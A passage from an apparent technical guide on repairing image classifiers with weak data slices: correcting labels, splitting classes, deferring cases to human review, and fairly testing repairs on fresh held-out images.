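Correcting or removing wrong training labels can improve the model, as the satellite experiment with suspicious labels suggests, while correcting test labels only improves the measurement of its performance. If the experts couldn't agree on a label, a clearer class definition will help more than another round of labelling.

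Splitting a class makes sense when it contains kinds that look different and that people can define. A developer could label cropland as "green" or "bare", train on both labels and merge them in the output. Alloula and colleagues tested a related idea by giving each subgroup its own output layer. On the chest X-rays, this raised the AUC by 0.07 when the subgroups were based on pacemakers, but it made results worse when they were based on the attribute that only showed the gap.

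When the images don't contain enough information, the safest choice may be to restrict the model's use and send those cases to a person. This is hard to do for a slice of one class, because nobody knows the true class of a new image. A rule that flags images near the weak cropland slice would also flag any real grassland that looks the same. Before adopting such a rule, the developer should count how many images of each class it would send for review.

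### Testing the repaired model on fresh images

A developer can't fairly test a repair on the images that revealed the weak slice, because the slice's accuracy on them may be low partly by chance. In the earlier example of ten random slices, retraining that only changed which images the model got wrong would appear to raise the worst slice's accuracy by about 13 points. The bias would be larger if the developer trained on some of those images, or tried several repairs and kept the best.

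The developer should therefore set aside images that weren't used to find the slice, train the repair or choose among repairs. The developer should assign these images to the original clusters using the original network's feature vectors, because retraining may change the latent space. Running both models on the same images then gives a precise comparison. If the new model corrects 40 mistakes on 200 fresh images from the slice and makes 10 new ones, accuracy on the slice rises by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. Repeating this count for every other slice would reveal any damage there, and a new search could look for weaknesses that the original clusters don't separate.
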